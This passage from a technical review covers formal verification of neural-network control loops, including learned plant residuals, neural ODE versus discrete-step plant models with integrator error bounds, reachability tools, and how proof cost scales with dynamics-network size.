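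A Lipschitz constant also discards the direction of the change, which bounds on the slope preserve. Each ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, so even a crude calculation puts the slope of r between −0.4 and 0. The slope of the whole loop is then between 0.1 and 0.5, and the magnitude of the next state is at most 0.5|x|. *Efficient interaction-aware interval analysis of neural network feedback loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2024) uses bounds on the plant's derivatives in a similar way to capture how the plant and the controller interact, and demonstrates the method on a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 states.

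The table follows the example for several steps. Every range is symmetric around zero, so it gives only the upper end.

| Treatment of the residual | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzed jointly with the physics | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.027 | 0 |
| Disturbance, range computed once | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.4 |
| Disturbance, range recomputed at each step | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.343 | 0 |
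| Linear bounds, computed once | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Slope bounds | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Lipschitz constant of 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0 |

The Lipschitz constant gives the widest range after one step but still allows a proof of convergence, because its bound on r shrinks with the state. With a fixed disturbance, the bound on r stays the same, so the computed range never falls below 0.4. The two bounds can be combined, because the fixed bound is tighter far from the equilibrium and the Lipschitz bound is tighter near it. Nghiem and colleagues mention a stability method that combines a worst-case error with a Lipschitz constant in this way, although it applies them to a neural controller.

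### When a disturbance is good enough

If the rest of the analysis is exact, replacing r with a disturbance of size at most d moves each end of the one-step range outward by at most 2d. In the example, d is 0.2 and the upper end rises from 0.3 to 0.7, which is the full 2d. If the residual were 0.2x instead, it would push in the same direction as the rest of the loop, and the exact range would be [−0.7, 0.7]. Using the disturbance would then give the same range in the first step. A safety margin of more than 2d is therefore always enough for one step, and a smaller margin may also be enough.

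The long-run effect of a disturbance depends on how strongly the loop contracts. If the loop without the residual multiplies the state by a factor c below 1 at each step, a disturbance of size d at each step eventually adds at most d/(1 − c) to the state. For d = 0.2, this bound is 0.4 when c = 0.5 and 4 when c = 0.95.

Li and colleagues' theorem on disturbances applies the same reasoning to a Lyapunov function V. Suppose V falls by at least a fraction κ at each step without the disturbance, and the disturbance adds at most ν to V. If ν/κ ≤ ρ, a trajectory that starts with V ≤ ρ keeps V ≤ ρ, provided it cannot leave the box on which the conditions hold. With V(x) = |x|, κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.2, this works for every ρ from 0.4 to 1. The simpler treatment therefore proves that the velocity stays in [−1, 1], but it cannot prove a one-step limit of 0.6 or convergence to zero.

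An analysis that treats the residual as a bounded disturbance cannot prove stability when the loop is stable only because of the residual. Suppose the physics equations and the controller together map the state x to 1.1x, and the residual adds drag of −0.2x, so the next state is 0.9x. Analyzing all three jointly proves that the state converges. If the analysis treats drag as a disturbance, the computed range of states grows at every step, even if the user recomputes the bound on drag each time.

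The same problem arises if the controller uses the residual. A controller that compensates for drag would output u = −0.5x − r(x), and the two copies of r would cancel to leave 0.5x. Bounding each copy separately gives [−0.9, 0.9] instead of [−0.5, 0.5].

The main advantage of treating the residual as a disturbance is that the closed-loop verifier does not have to analyze the residual network, so the network can be large. The user can also change the controller without bounding r again, as long as the states and actions stay within the ranges already covered. The disturbance can also include an allowance for the model's remaining error. When the residual is small and the margin is comfortable, this approach is a sensible first attempt, and the user can join the networks if it fails.

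### Residuals in practice

None of the works discussed here verifies a closed loop whose plant combines physics with a trained residual. The closest examples either use the residual during control, with a proof written by hand, or apply the disturbance method to a different source of error. The small model x + 0.1·N(x) from Li and colleagues has the right form, but in place of physics equations it has only the assumption that the state does not change.

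The drone controller of Shi and colleagues uses a neural network to predict the aerodynamic force, and subtracts this prediction from the force it commands from the rotors. A perfect prediction would cancel the actual aerodynamic force. But that force depends on the motor speeds, which the controller has not yet computed, so the controller uses the previous speeds in its prediction. The network's Lipschitz constant limits the resulting error. Shi and colleagues fixed this constant in advance by rescaling every weight matrix during training, a technique known as spectral normalization.

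Their stability proof shows that a combined position and velocity error shrinks exponentially until its size is at most

ε/(k − Lq)

where ε is the largest error in the predicted force, k is the smallest feedback gain, L is the Lipschitz constant, and q limits how much the action changes between steps relative to the tracking error. The result requires k to be greater than Lq. It holds for a network of any size, because the proof uses only L and ε. However, Shi and colleagues assumed that ε was bounded and did not compute it. Flight data alone cannot provide a guaranteed value, since the largest error may occur in a state that the drone never visited.

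In flight tests, adding the network to the controller reduced the height error at landing from 0.13 meters to zero. On a path just above a table, the height error fell from 0.153 to 0.027 meters. Without spectral normalization, the controller could produce unexpected outputs that crashed the drone. These results support the model and the training method, but they do not replace a bound on ε.

*Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees* (2024) keeps the quadrotor's equations of motion and represents the unmodeled aerodynamic effects as one added force. Its adaptive controller updates the network during use, so a verifier's bound on one set of weights would no longer apply after an update.

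Nghiem and colleagues describe an older approach that separates safety from performance. The controller plans with a simple linear model to satisfy the safety constraints and a learned model to improve performance. The safety argument requires a bound on how far the real system can depart from the linear model, but it does not require the learned model to be accurate.

Such bounds are often assumed. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) computes an invariant region for a planar quadrotor in wind, which it models as a disturbance of at most 0.003 in the horizontal acceleration. Gravitational acceleration in the same equations is about 9.8. The wind limit is assumed in the problem statement, not derived from a trained residual.

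Nghiem and colleagues also report a case in which a solver did compute the bound. The plant is a power converter with a linear model and two state variables, current and voltage. The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, trained on 5,000 samples to imitate a predictive controller, which plans ahead by solving an optimization problem at each step. The designers made the predictive controller robust to errors of up to 0.1 in its action. Solving a MILP showed that the network's action differs from the predictive controller's by at most 0.073 over the operating region, so the predictive controller's guarantees of stability and constraint satisfaction also hold for the network, without a separate proof for the closed loop.

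The same calculation could cover a plant residual that acts through the same input as the controller. The controller's error and the residual would have to share the allowance of 0.1, which leaves 0.027 for the residual. For the guarantee to cover more than the linear model, the error from linearizing the converter's equations would also have to fit within that allowance.

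## Continuous-time neural ODE plants and discrete step networks

A dynamics network predicts the state at the next control update and gives no prediction for the time in between. A neural ODE instead uses a network f for the rate of change,

dx/dt = f(x, u),

so its solution describes the state at every moment. People who verify learned plants disagree about which model to use. A step network joins directly with the controller, as in all the methods above. The solution of a neural ODE is not a finite network, so the user needs either a different kind of tool or an approximation.

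A system can violate a bound between updates even if a step network satisfies it at every update. Suppose the rotating loop from the section on unrolling turns continuously, and a step network predicts its state after every quarter turn. Each step maps the square [−1, 1]² onto itself, so a verifier can prove that neither coordinate ever exceeds 1 at an update. But a trajectory that starts at (1, 1) passes through (0, 1.41) halfway to the next update. If there is only one state variable and the controller holds its action constant between updates, the state stays between its values at those updates because it moves in only one direction.

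A neural ODE works at any sampling period. If an engineer speeds up a controller from 10 to 20 Hz, the same learned vector field f applies. A step network trained on steps of 0.1 seconds cannot predict the state after 0.05 seconds, so it needs retraining.

### Following the state between updates

A digital controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action until the next reading. Shen and Chou model this by adding the action u to the state, with du/dt = 0 between readings. At each update, their analysis bounds the action with a network verifier, then encloses all solutions of the ODE until the next update. This enclosure, called a flowpipe, is a chain of sets, each containing every state the model can occupy during one short interval.

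The running example becomes a neural ODE with f(x, u) = F(x, u) − x and an update every second. Starting from x = −1, the controller outputs u = 0.5. Suppose we guess that the state stays in [−1, −0.5] for the first half second. On that range f lies between 0.5 and 0.75, so the state can only reach points in [−1, −0.625]. This interval lies inside the guess, which proves the guess correct. After half a second the state is in [−0.75, −0.625], and the true value is −0.668. If the computed interval had extended beyond the guess, a tool would have tried a larger guess or a shorter time.

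Boxes like these become loose quickly, so most tools use richer shapes. Flow\* uses Taylor models, each of which is a polynomial in the initial state and time, plus an interval that covers the error. The polynomial preserves relations between state variables, as star sets do. CORA can replace f with a linear system near the center of the current set, move a zonotope along the linear solution, and enlarge it by a bound on the linearization error.

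These tools are intended to be sound, but users have to trust the code. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) reports that few of the algorithms have been formally verified.

### What a ReLU does to a smooth method

A ReLU has no derivative at zero, which affects both Taylor expansions and linearization errors. In the example, x + u changes sign after 0.81 seconds. Until then, x changes at a rate of −0.5x + 0.25, and afterwards at a constant rate of 0.5. The state after one second is −0.405. A Taylor series that starts at time zero uses only the first formula, so it converges to −0.410 however many terms we add.

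*Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) avoids non-smooth dynamics by assuming smooth activations, such as tanh or sigmoid, in the neural ODE. With ReLUs, a tool can split the flowpipe wherever a neuron's input changes sign, as Abate and colleagues do when they turn a ReLU model into a hybrid automaton. The other remedy is to enclose each ReLU between two lines and add the gap to the error interval, which is sound but looser.

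Smooth activations also allow the opposite conversion, from the controller to an ODE. The sigmoid σ satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so a flowpipe tool can compute a sigmoid neuron's output as the solution of a quadratic differential equation. Manganaris and colleagues describe a 2019 method that does this, but say that early approaches of this kind often had large over-approximation errors.

### An integrator step as a network

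Numerical solvers provide a way back to ordinary networks. Euler's method, the simplest solver, assumes that the rate stays constant for a time h:

next state = x + h·f(x, u)

If f is a ReLU network, so is this step. It needs one copy of f and a skip connection. The classical Runge–Kutta method evaluates f four times:

k₁ = f(x, u)

k₂ = f(x + (h/2)k₁, u)

k₃ = f(x + (h/2)k₂, u)

k₄ = f(x + h·k₃, u)

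next state = x + (h/6)(k₁ + 2k₂ + 2k₃ + k₄)

Every operation outside f is affine, so the result is also a ReLU network, with four copies of f in series. A user can join either step with the controller and apply any of the methods above, but the extra copies of f make the network to be verified larger.

In the running example, a single one-second Euler step is exactly the dynamics network F. In the table, x starts at −1 and u stays at 0.5.

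| Solver | Copies of f | State after one second | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, h = 1 | 1 | −0.250 | 0.155 |
| Euler, h = 0.5 | 2 | −0.344 | 0.062 |
| Euler, h = 0.25 | 4 | −0.379 | 0.026 |
| Runge–Kutta, h = 1 | 4 | −0.401 | 0.004 |
| Exact solution | – | −0.405 | 0 |

With four copies of f, Runge–Kutta is about six times as accurate as Euler. Its error would have been another twelve times smaller if no ReLU input had changed sign during the integration. The standard error estimates for Runge–Kutta assume that f is several times differentiable, so they do not hold for a ReLU network.

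The difference between the step network and the neural ODE can change whether a safety property holds. From initial states in [−1, 1], the step network reaches [−0.25, 0.5] and the neural ODE reaches [−0.405, 0.5]. The upper limit of 0.6 holds for both, but a lower limit of −0.3 holds only for the step network.

### How far Euler's method can be from the solution

Euler's method has an error bound that doesn't use derivatives of f. Suppose the state's velocity f has magnitude at most M and Lipschitz constant L. In time s the state moves by at most Ms, so its velocity changes by at most LMs. Integrating this change over a step of length h gives an error of at most LMh²/2.

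Each step can also magnify the error it inherits. Two states a distance e apart are at most (1 + hL)e apart after an Euler step, so

eₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 + hL)eₖ + LMh²/2.

Starting from zero error, K steps that cover a total time T = Kh give

e_K ≤ (Mh/2)((1 + hL)ᴷ − 1) ≤ (Mh/2)(e^(LT) − 1).

For M = 1, L = 2, h = 0.05 and T = 1, the bound is about 0.16. Halving h halves the bound but doubles the number of copies, so reducing the bound to 0.01 would take 320 copies. With h = 0.05 and T = 2, the bound is 1.34. The bound grows exponentially with T even when all trajectories converge, because L measures only the size of the slope of f. In the running example with h = 1, M is 0.75 and L is 0.5 while the action is held, which gives a bound of 0.24. The actual error is 0.155. *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with constant weights* (2019) also analyzes the gap between the discretized and continuous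 trajectories.

Over several control periods, an error in the state also changes the action. The bound still holds if L is at least Lₓ + LᵤL_π, where Lₓ and Lᵤ are the Lipschitz constants of f in the state and the action, and L_π is that of the controller.

Between steps, the state is always within Mh/2 of its value at the nearest step. Adding this to the error bound gives (Mh/2)e^(LT), or 0.18 in the example above. If every set computed for the Euler network stays at least that far from the unsafe region, the neural ODE is safe at all times up to T. A step network trained directly on samples has no f to compute M from, so its user would need a bound on speed from elsewhere, such as a vehicle's top speed.

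Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, use a set of possible errors instead of a single number. They compare a neural ODE at time 1 with one Euler step of length 1, which has the form of a residual network (ResNet). The difference is ½f′(x)f(x) at some state x along the trajectory. With several state variables, x may differ between coordinates, but a box containing all possible values of this expression still contains the error.

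For dx/dt = −0.5x with x starting in [0, 1], the Euler step gives [0, 0.5] and the error ½(−0.5)(−0.5x) lies in [0, 0.125]. The solution therefore lies in [0, 0.625], and its true upper end is 0.607. The bound (M/2)(e^L − 1) must allow for errors in both directions, so it gives [−0.16, 0.66].

The error set can be used in either direction, so a proof for either model can carry over to the other. In AIhub's *Formal verification for safety evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (2026), Sayed says the idea came mainly from the lack of tools for neural ODEs. However, the method still depends on such a tool, because it must enclose the neural ODE's states over the whole time interval before it can bound the error. The method helps most when a crude enclosure is enough for the error set but too loose for the safety proof.

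### Neural ODE plants in NNV

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues extended NNV to models that mix ordinary layers with neural ODEs. An unrolled control loop has this form because its controller layers alternate with a neural ODE for the plant. Star sets also handle any linear ODEs, and CORA handles the nonlinear ones, as it does for NNV's other plants. The analysis is sound but incomplete.

The extension was compared with three other tools on neural ODEs without a separate controller. The table gives times in seconds, with a two-hour limit.

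| Model | Horizon | Flow\* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNV extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 10 s | 4.0 | no result | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| Nonlinear spiral | 10 s | timed out | 106.4 | 58.9 | 47.4 |
| Fixed-point attractor | 10 s | timed out | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| Cart and pole | 2 s | timed out | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

JuliaReach also gave the tightest sets on everything except the linear spiral. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried only three to five settings per tool and say that experts might do better, so Flow\*'s failures are weak evidence against Taylor models. GoTube builds on *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2020). Its bounds hold only with a chosen probability, so it is not sound in the sense used here.

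The models are small. The nonlinear spiral, for example, has one layer of ten tanh neurons. The cart and pole start from an uncertainty of only 0.0001. Computation time rose sharply with the number of state variables. With fixed-step zonotopes, the fastest of four methods, adding one variable to a damped oscillator raised the time from 34 to 146 seconds, and adding another raised it to 441. The other three methods timed out on the largest model. On the smaller ones, the sets from the four methods differed only slightly in size.

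Their car-following experiment comes closest to the loops considered here because it has both a neural controller and a learned plant. The plant's network predicts how quickly the two cars' accelerations change, and known equations give the speeds and positions. They verified the same controller with three plants.

| Plant | Time |
|---|---|
| Neural ODE with linear activations | 0.86 s |
| Original equations | 14.9 s |
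| Neural ODE with 14 tanh neurons | 998.7 s |

All three loops were safe. The reachable set was smallest with the original equations and largest with the linear model. Replacing the equations with a small nonlinear network made verification 67 times slower, which is another reason to keep the equations when they are available.

*Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) presents a newer method that uses a simpler shape, a box, to enclose the reachable set faster. Mixed monotonicity allows the box's lower and upper corners to be computed together as one solution of an ODE with twice as many variables. Because solutions of an ODE never cross, states that start inside a set also stay enclosed by those that start on its boundary. The method therefore needs to bound only the states that start on the boundary, whose faces are thinner than the whole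 set. It trades tightness for efficiency, as the paper's subtitle indicates.

### Taylor models and CROWN together

Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, handles both kinds of plant. It describes a set as

c + Az + I

where z ranges over a box, A keeps the linear relations between variables, and the interval I covers the rest. For a neural component, it runs CROWN with the same slope for the upper and lower bounds, so the output has this form again. Earlier combinations of Taylor models and CROWN reduced the set to a box before each network, which discarded those relations.

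Equal slopes make the bounds looser. In the running example, using parallel lines for all four ReLUs bounds the next state to [−0.75, 0.94], which is too wide to prove the limit of 0.6 without a cut at x = 0. But every set then takes the same amount of memory, which suits a graphics processor.

In discrete time, Shen and Chou tested a random dynamics network with three layers of 96 neurons over ten steps. DiffReach was about 100 times faster than a CROWN analysis of all the steps jointly, and its sets were slightly larger. For one set of bounds, splitting the initial set into eight parts reduced the volume from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised the time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Twenty iterations of gradient-based refinement gave a volume of 18.2 in 108 milliseconds.

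The continuous-time speed test used a quadrotor's equations of motion, not a neural ODE. The comparison tool, immrax, which propagates intervals, was slightly faster, but up to 95 per cent of its results had infinite volume.

Shen and Chou use a neural ODE for a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped object. The task has five state variables, and the neural ODE and the controller each have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They trained a separate discrete network for planning, so one system uses both kinds of model. Penalizing large reachable sets during training gave much tighter bounds across their tasks, with only slightly worse predictions and tracking. The planner ran at about 10 Hz on a real robot arm, but they did not measure its success rate there.

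Long horizons were harder in continuous time. Shen and Chou divided the volume of each computed set by the volume that sampled trajectories covered. On the quadrotor, extending the horizon fivefold raised the median ratio from 1.3 to 1.9 for the discrete model and from 1.9 to 18.6 for the continuous one. The 18.6 figure excludes the 42 per cent of continuous runs whose sets became infinite. Splitting the initial set into eight parts lowered the share of such runs to 24 per cent and the median ratio to 6.2. But the discrete model is a network that predicts three position coordinates, while the continuous test has a neural controller and equations with 12 state variables. Much of the gap may therefore come from differences between the systems rather than from the treatment of time.

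### When the controller acts continuously

Cai and colleagues found that faster controllers were harder to verify, because the analysis restarts more often. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) studies the limit in which the controller updates its action continuously. If the plant were a neural ODE, the loop would then be dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), which is a single neural ODE, just as G is a single step network.

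Their own plant is a set of equations for a taxiing aircraft. They divided the state space into 16,384 cells and replaced the controller in each cell with a linear function plus an uncertainty, then used CORA to find which cells the aircraft could enter next. When the controller's action was held constant between updates, the aircraft provably stayed on the runway from 90 per cent of cells at 1 Hz, 76 per cent at 10 Hz and none at 100 Hz. When the action was updated continuously, the figure was 84 per cent.

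These percentages rest on the assumption that the linear functions and their uncertainties contain the controller's output. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to prove this with α,β-CROWN and nnenum, but the tools gave no answer for about 80 per cent of the cells and found a few counterexamples. Widening the uncertainties by 10 per cent changed the result only to 83 per cent, but the check still failed for most cells, so the result is not yet proven.

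### Which model the proof covers

A flowpipe covers the exact solution of the neural ODE, including the time between updates. A proof about an Euler or Runge–Kutta network covers only that solver's output, unless the user adds an error bound such as the one above.

Sometimes the solver's discrete step is a better model to verify than the ODE's exact solution. *ResNet After All* shows that a neural ODE trained with an overly coarse solver can lose much of its accuracy when a more precise solver replaces it. Such a network has learned to compensate for the solver's errors, so the solver's step fits the data better than the exact solution does. A proof based on a flowpipe of the ODE would then apply to a model that predicts the plant less well. Relying on such a network at a new sampling period would also be unwise. To decide which model to verify, the user can run the trained network with a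 much smaller step and check whether its predictions change.

Some solvers adjust their step size during integration, so different initial states can lead to different sequences of steps. *Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* restricts the solver to a discrete set of step sizes. The possible sequences then form a graph, and a verifier can propagate bounds through it.

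Long horizons are difficult in the worst case for both kinds of model. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) considers discretized piecewise-linear neural ODEs with only five state variables. Deciding whether a trajectory of such a system enters a given region is NP-complete if the problem size counts every time step. With no time limit, the problem is undecidable, as it is for the step networks discussed earlier.

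None of these works applies both a flowpipe and an integrator network to the same f and controller, so there is no direct measurement of which is faster or tighter. For a ReLU f, the integrator network is the more natural starting point because existing verifiers can treat the ReLU kinks exactly and the Euler bound needs no derivatives. A flowpipe suits a smooth f with few state variables, particularly when the plant's state changes a lot between updates, because M and h then make the Euler bound too large to use.

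## How the cost grows with the dynamics network

A Runge–Kutta step puts four copies of the learned vector field into every time step, and a more accurate plant model often needs more neurons. Both make the network being verified larger. This increases the number of cases an exact search may have to try, the arithmetic in each bounding pass, and the memory needed for the unrolled network, each at a different rate.

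### The worst case

In the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed violation quickly shows whether it is real, but no known algorithm can quickly find a violation, or rule one out, for every network.

A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logical formula with n true-or-false variables and m clauses, such as "a or b or not c". Build a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and let its output be the sum of these terms:

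- For each variable x, |x − 0.5| = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x). This reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when x is exactly 0 or 1.
- For each clause, a term such as 1 − ReLU(c − a − b). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.

The output reaches n/2 + m only if every term is at its maximum, which means the inputs satisfy the formula. A verifier that can decide whether the output always stays below n/2 + m can therefore decide whether the formula has a solution, which is a standard NP-complete problem. The network needs only one hidden layer, with 2n + m ReLUs. It could serve as the dynamics network of a one-step loop, so a large dynamics network can make verification hard even if the controller always outputs zero.

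For a loop of K steps, let U_c and U_f be the numbers of unstable neurons per step in the controller and the dynamics network. Each unstable neuron has two cases, so there are up to

2^(K(U_c + U_f))

combinations, most of which usually cannot occur.

### A plant with 64 or 512 neurons per layer

Suppose K = 10 and the controller has two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. With a dynamics network of the same size, each step has 256 ReLUs and the unrolled network has 2,560. Widening the dynamics network's two layers to 512 ReLUs each raises the total to 11,520. If every neuron were unstable, the number of combinations would have 771 digits with the smaller dynamics network and 3,468 with the larger one, and no solver could try them all in either case.

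The amount of computation in one bounding pass is far more predictable. To bound a single output, CROWN multiplies a row of coefficients by each weight matrix in turn, which takes w² multiplications for a matrix between two layers of width w. The matrix between the two hidden layers of the dynamics network has 4,096 entries at width 64 and 262,144 at width 512, a 64-fold increase. But CROWN also has to bound the input to every hidden neuron. Bounding a layer of w neurons takes w rows of coefficients, so the number of multiplications for that matrix grows with w³, a 512-fold increase between the same two widths.

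Each hidden layer needs its own backward pass, so the number of substitutions also grows with the square of the depth. The table compares the two plants with a third that has as many ReLUs as the larger one, arranged in 16 layers of 64.

| Dynamics network | ReLUs over ten steps | Multiplications to bound every hidden neuron | Substitutions through a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 64 | 2,560 | 0.1 billion | 820 |
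| 2 layers of 512 | 11,520 | 15.2 billion | 820 |
| 16 layers of 64 | 11,520 | 3.8 billion | 16,290 |

(The multiplications are for upper bounds only and leave out the small matrices that connect the networks to the state and the action.)

The wide plant needs about 145 times as much arithmetic as the small one, but a graphics processor can do much of it in parallel. At ten trillion multiplications per second, its 15.2 billion multiplications would take 1.5 milliseconds. The substitutions, however, must happen one after another, because each layer's lines depend on the ranges of the layers before it. The deep plant needs a quarter of the wide plant's arithmetic but 20 times as many substitutions, so it may well be slower to bound.

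The verifier repeats the pass for every box it splits off and every time it adjusts the slopes, so if the pass is slow, it can examine fewer boxes before the time limit.

### Memory

A plain bounding pass can discard its coefficients as it goes, but adjusting slopes or training a controller requires gradients, which usually means storing the coefficients. The pass from each hidden neuron has one coefficient for every neuron in the earlier layers, so N neurons require roughly N²/2 coefficients. At four bytes each, these take up 13 megabytes for 2,560 neurons and 265 megabytes for 11,520.

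These amounts are for a single box. A 24-gigabyte graphics processor that stored nothing else could hold the coefficients of about 1,800 boxes with the small plant but only 90 with the large one. Splitting the horizon into two-step segments would reduce the large plant's requirement to 11 megabytes per box but would loosen the bounds.

Some methods need a large matrix even without gradients. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) describes each activation by quadratic inequalities instead of lines and combines them in a semidefinite program. The program's main matrix has a row and a column for every hidden neuron in the network, so for the unrolled loop, the larger plant would give a matrix with 20 times as many entries.

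### Why unstable neurons matter more than size

A stable ReLU adds arithmetic but no cases or relaxation error, so the difficulty of a proof depends mainly on how many neurons are unstable. That number depends on the sets of values that reach the neurons.

Suppose a dynamics network has one state variable and one hidden layer whose neurons switch on or off at points spread evenly over [−1, 1]. An initial interval of width 0.1 contains about 3 of these points on average if the layer has 64 neurons, and about 26 if it has 512. The table gives the average total number of unstable neurons in the dynamics network over ten steps.

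| Width of the computed set | 64 neurons | 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Halves at each step | 6 | 51 |
| Grows by 20 per cent at each step | 83 | 665 |

The large network with shrinking sets has fewer unstable neurons than the small network with growing ones. Doubling the width of the initial interval doubles every number in the table.

A later step has more unstable neurons than an earlier one only if its computed set is wider or lies where more neurons switch. The set may widen because the trajectories themselves spread out or because the bounds are loose. If the bounds are loose, the extra unstable neurons loosen the next step's bounds further.

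Zhang and Xu likewise say that the number of unstable neurons their hybrid zonotopes must represent depends on the size of the initial set, the size of the network and the number of steps. They generally prefer to work forward from the initial set, because it is usually much smaller than the whole state space and so makes fewer neurons unstable. Finding the exact input ranges of a layer would take two MILPs per neuron, or 1,024 for a layer of 512, so they use CROWN's bounds instead.

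More unstable neurons do not always make the bounds looser. Suppose the network approximates x², and each neuron adds a small positive change in slope. Over any interval, the upper lines of all the neurons add up to the straight line between the endpoints of the network's graph. For an interval of width r, this line is at most about r²/4 above the curve, whether the network has 64 neurons or 512. The wider network has more unstable neurons, but each has a smaller weight. Trained networks often have looser bounds, because the effects of positive and negative weights cancel in the output while their relaxation errors add up.

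### What the measurements show

The horizon is the easiest variable to isolate, because both networks stay the same when it changes. Wu and colleagues timed training with bounds computed on one unrolled network for three tasks. Increasing the horizon from 5 to 20 steps multiplied the time by 13 for vehicle avoidance, 17 for the planar quadrotor and 19 for lane following. If time grew with the square of the depth, the factor would be 16, so the measurements fit the calculation well. But they include the time for computing gradients, and the dynamics networks are very small.

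Timings of single networks also suggest that depth matters more than width for this kind of verifier. Khalife and colleagues report that α-CROWN's running time stayed roughly stable as the input dimension and layer width grew, but rose mainly with depth, from about 3.3 seconds for two layers to as much as 23.2 seconds for six. These networks were not control loops, but unrolling a loop also adds depth.

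The effect of depth on runtime varies greatly between methods. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) compares four methods on random tanh networks with one, two and three hidden layers. The paper's own method, which gives tight sets, took 0.05, 1.9 and 47.5 seconds, respectively. Ordinary zonotopes took 0.002 to 0.003 seconds at every depth.

More state variables mean more directions to split. Computation time for the damped oscillator of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues rose steeply with each added variable, although the dynamics also changed. Splitting every direction soon becomes impossible. Wu and colleagues stopped splitting a cell once it reached a minimum size of 0.025 for lane following and 0.00625 for the three-dimensional quadrotor. A uniform grid of such cells over the initial set would have 12,800 cells for lane following, which has three state variables, and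 about 10¹⁶ for the quadrotor, which has 12. Wu and colleagues therefore split first along the variables in the safety limits, such as position and angle.

Few studies change only the size of the plant model. Wei and Liu came close in a test with a simulated vehicle, where their MILP controller exceeded its time limit when they doubled the width of a three-layer model and kept the vehicle and task the same. However, their problem covered a single step from a known state and had no controller network.

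In the benchmarks of Dutta and colleagues, the plant, the controller and the number of joined steps vary together. The layer sizes suggest that the last hidden layer in each joined network belongs to the dynamics network. If so, three of the benchmarks with three state variables compare as follows.

| Last hidden layer | All hidden neurons per step | Steps joined in each query | Time for the reachable sets |
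|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 478 | 1 | 48 s |
| 600 | 778 | 2 | 153 s |
| 300 | 425 | 5 | 3,786 s |

The first two networks differ in architecture only in their last hidden layer, and the larger one took about three times as long to verify. But they model different systems, and the larger network's queries covered twice as many steps. The third network has the fewest neurons per step but took by far the longest, which suggests that the number of joined steps can matter more than the size of the dynamics network.

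None of the works discussed here measures how the time needed for a sound proof changes when only the dynamics network grows and the controller, property and horizon stay fixed. This would be easy to test by training dynamics networks of several widths on the same data and verifying each with the same controller.

### Can a more accurate plant prevent a proof?

An exact solver with a time limit can run out of time before it finishes verifying the combined network, as Dai and colleagues found with the three-dimensional quadrotor. It would finish eventually without the limit, but the user may not be able to wait that long.

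Accuracy also makes some proofs possible. For the result to cover the real plant, the model's error plus the looseness of the bounds must fit within the safety margin. With the running example's margin of 0.1, a small network with an error of 0.12 cannot support the proof even if its bounds are exact. A larger network with an error of 0.03 can, as long as its bounds are loose by less than 0.07. The best network is therefore large enough to be accurate but small enough to bound tightly.

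Shen and colleagues argue that the size limit comes largely from MILP solvers, which make little use of graphics processors. Their planner handled a dynamics network with roughly twice as many parameters as the plant with two layers of 512. The planner also accepts graph neural networks, which describe a scene as interacting objects or particles.

This is good evidence that large models are practical for planning, but weaker evidence for verification, because the planner's bounds are not sound. Planning is harder in one respect, because the search space has kH dimensions for k action variables and a horizon of H steps, while a verifier with a fixed controller and no disturbances only has to split the set of initial states. But a planner can stop as soon as it finds a good plan, while a verifier has to prove the property on every box.

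The braking-car example from Cai and colleagues comes closer to a sound proof with a large network, because α,β-CROWN bounded three joined control periods at 10 Hz in about two minutes of GPU time per cell. But the large networks are in the camera model and the controller, and the plant is linear.

On this evidence, linear bounds may still work for a loop with a wider dynamics network, especially if the initial set is small and the loop contracts. A deeper network is more of a concern because its extra layers recur at every time step. A user can also reduce the number of ReLUs directly. Shen and colleagues mention earlier work that planned with sparsified dynamics networks, which have fewer ReLUs, so that a MILP solver could find a global optimum, but they say this approach still struggles with large networks.

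Several small networks can also replace one large plant network. *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems* (Yang, Mo and Xiang, 2024) divides the state space into regions and trains a network with 20 ReLUs for each. The paper compares this approach with a single 200-ReLU network on recorded handwriting motions. For one shape, merging regions that one network could model well enough reduced their number from 37 to 12.

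In a model with two state variables, such as the position of a pen, one hidden layer of N ReLUs has at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 linear pieces, or 211 for 20 neurons and 20,101 for 200. The verifier therefore has far fewer cases to check when a small set of states stays inside one region, because it needs only that region's network. If the set overlaps several regions, the verifier has to run the network for each of those regions and combine the results, and the number of possible region sequences can multiply over many steps.

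Yang, Mo and Xiang avoid following long sequences by dividing the state space into cells and computing which cells the model can enter in one step from each cell. This gives a graph, which they can use to check, for example, whether any path leads to a given cell. Because each step starts again from the whole cell, not just the states reached in it, the graph may contain paths that no trajectory follows.

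In the four shapes they list, the small networks trained 20 to 50 times faster than the large one, but their error was about four to five times as high. They did not time verification with either model, so the experiment does not show how much faster a proof would be with the small networks.
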